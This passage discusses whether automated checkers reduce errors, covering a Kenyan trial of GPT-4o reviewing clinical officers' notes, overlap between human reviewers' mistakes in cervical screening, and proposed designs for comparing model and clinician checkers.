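A trial in Kenya tested whether a software checker improved patients' outcomes, though it checked clinicians rather than another AI system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 private clinics where clinical officers, who have three years of training, provide most of the care. GPT-4o reviewed what the officers typed into the patient's record and displayed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. The officers could accept, change or ignore its advice.

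The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure within 14 days included return visits for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

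The raw percentages slightly favour care without the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. They probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The trial did not show a clear effect, but its planners had aimed to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

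The tool improved some of the officers' work. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The review of red alerts did not measure how many serious mistakes received a green light.

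Much of the potential benefit may have been lost after the alert appeared. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officers' response to the advice justified in only 284 cases. A system that applied every correction automatically could avoid this, but it would also apply the unsafe ones.

The Kenyan result may not carry over to software that checks other software. A clinical officer and a language model probably share fewer mistakes than two language models do, so the Kenyan clinics would have been a favourable setting for a checker. But a hospital could require a response to every alert, which the Kenyan clinics did not.

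### Human second readers share errors too

Supporters of automated checkers can reply that human reviewers are not independent either. Two radiologists may both overlook a faint cancer in dense breast tissue, and two physicians trained at the same hospital may make the same wrong assumption. Automation bias can also lead reviewers to repeat the software's mistakes. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites a study of a language-model tool in African primary care in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes.

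Cervical screening gives a rough idea of how strongly human errors can overlap. In the analysis by Renshaw and colleagues, the rescreeners' miss rate was 73%, more than three times that of the original screening, so the original rate was below about 24%. If the rescreeners would have missed the same share of abnormal slides as the original screeners on a first reading, the correlation between the two sets of misses was at least 0.64. Some of this correlation may reflect falling vigilance rather than slides that both groups found difficult, but the effect on patients is the same.

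A fair comparison would test software and people on the same errors. Researchers could give one model's outputs, both correct and incorrect, to four checkers: the same model, a model from another developer, clinicians who see the first model's answer, and clinicians who judge the case before seeing it. They would count how many of the first model's errors each checker caught and how many correct outputs it rejected. A separate panel would have to establish the right answers without seeing the checkers' verdicts, because using one checker's opinion as the standard would favour checkers that tend to agree with it.

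Researchers could start by testing checkers cheaply on files from completed drug trials. In PARADISE-MI and DELIVER, the software's unflagged classifications differed from the committees' decisions on roughly 200 of about 2,100 events. A second model could process all 2,100 files quickly, while a physician working at the pace of Duke's committee would need about 470 hours. If a new panel confirmed that the software was wrong on most of the 200, researchers could estimate the share of errors each checker caught to within about eight percentage points. They could also see whether the checkers missed the same errors, which would help show whether adding a physician to a second model would catch more errors than adding a third model.
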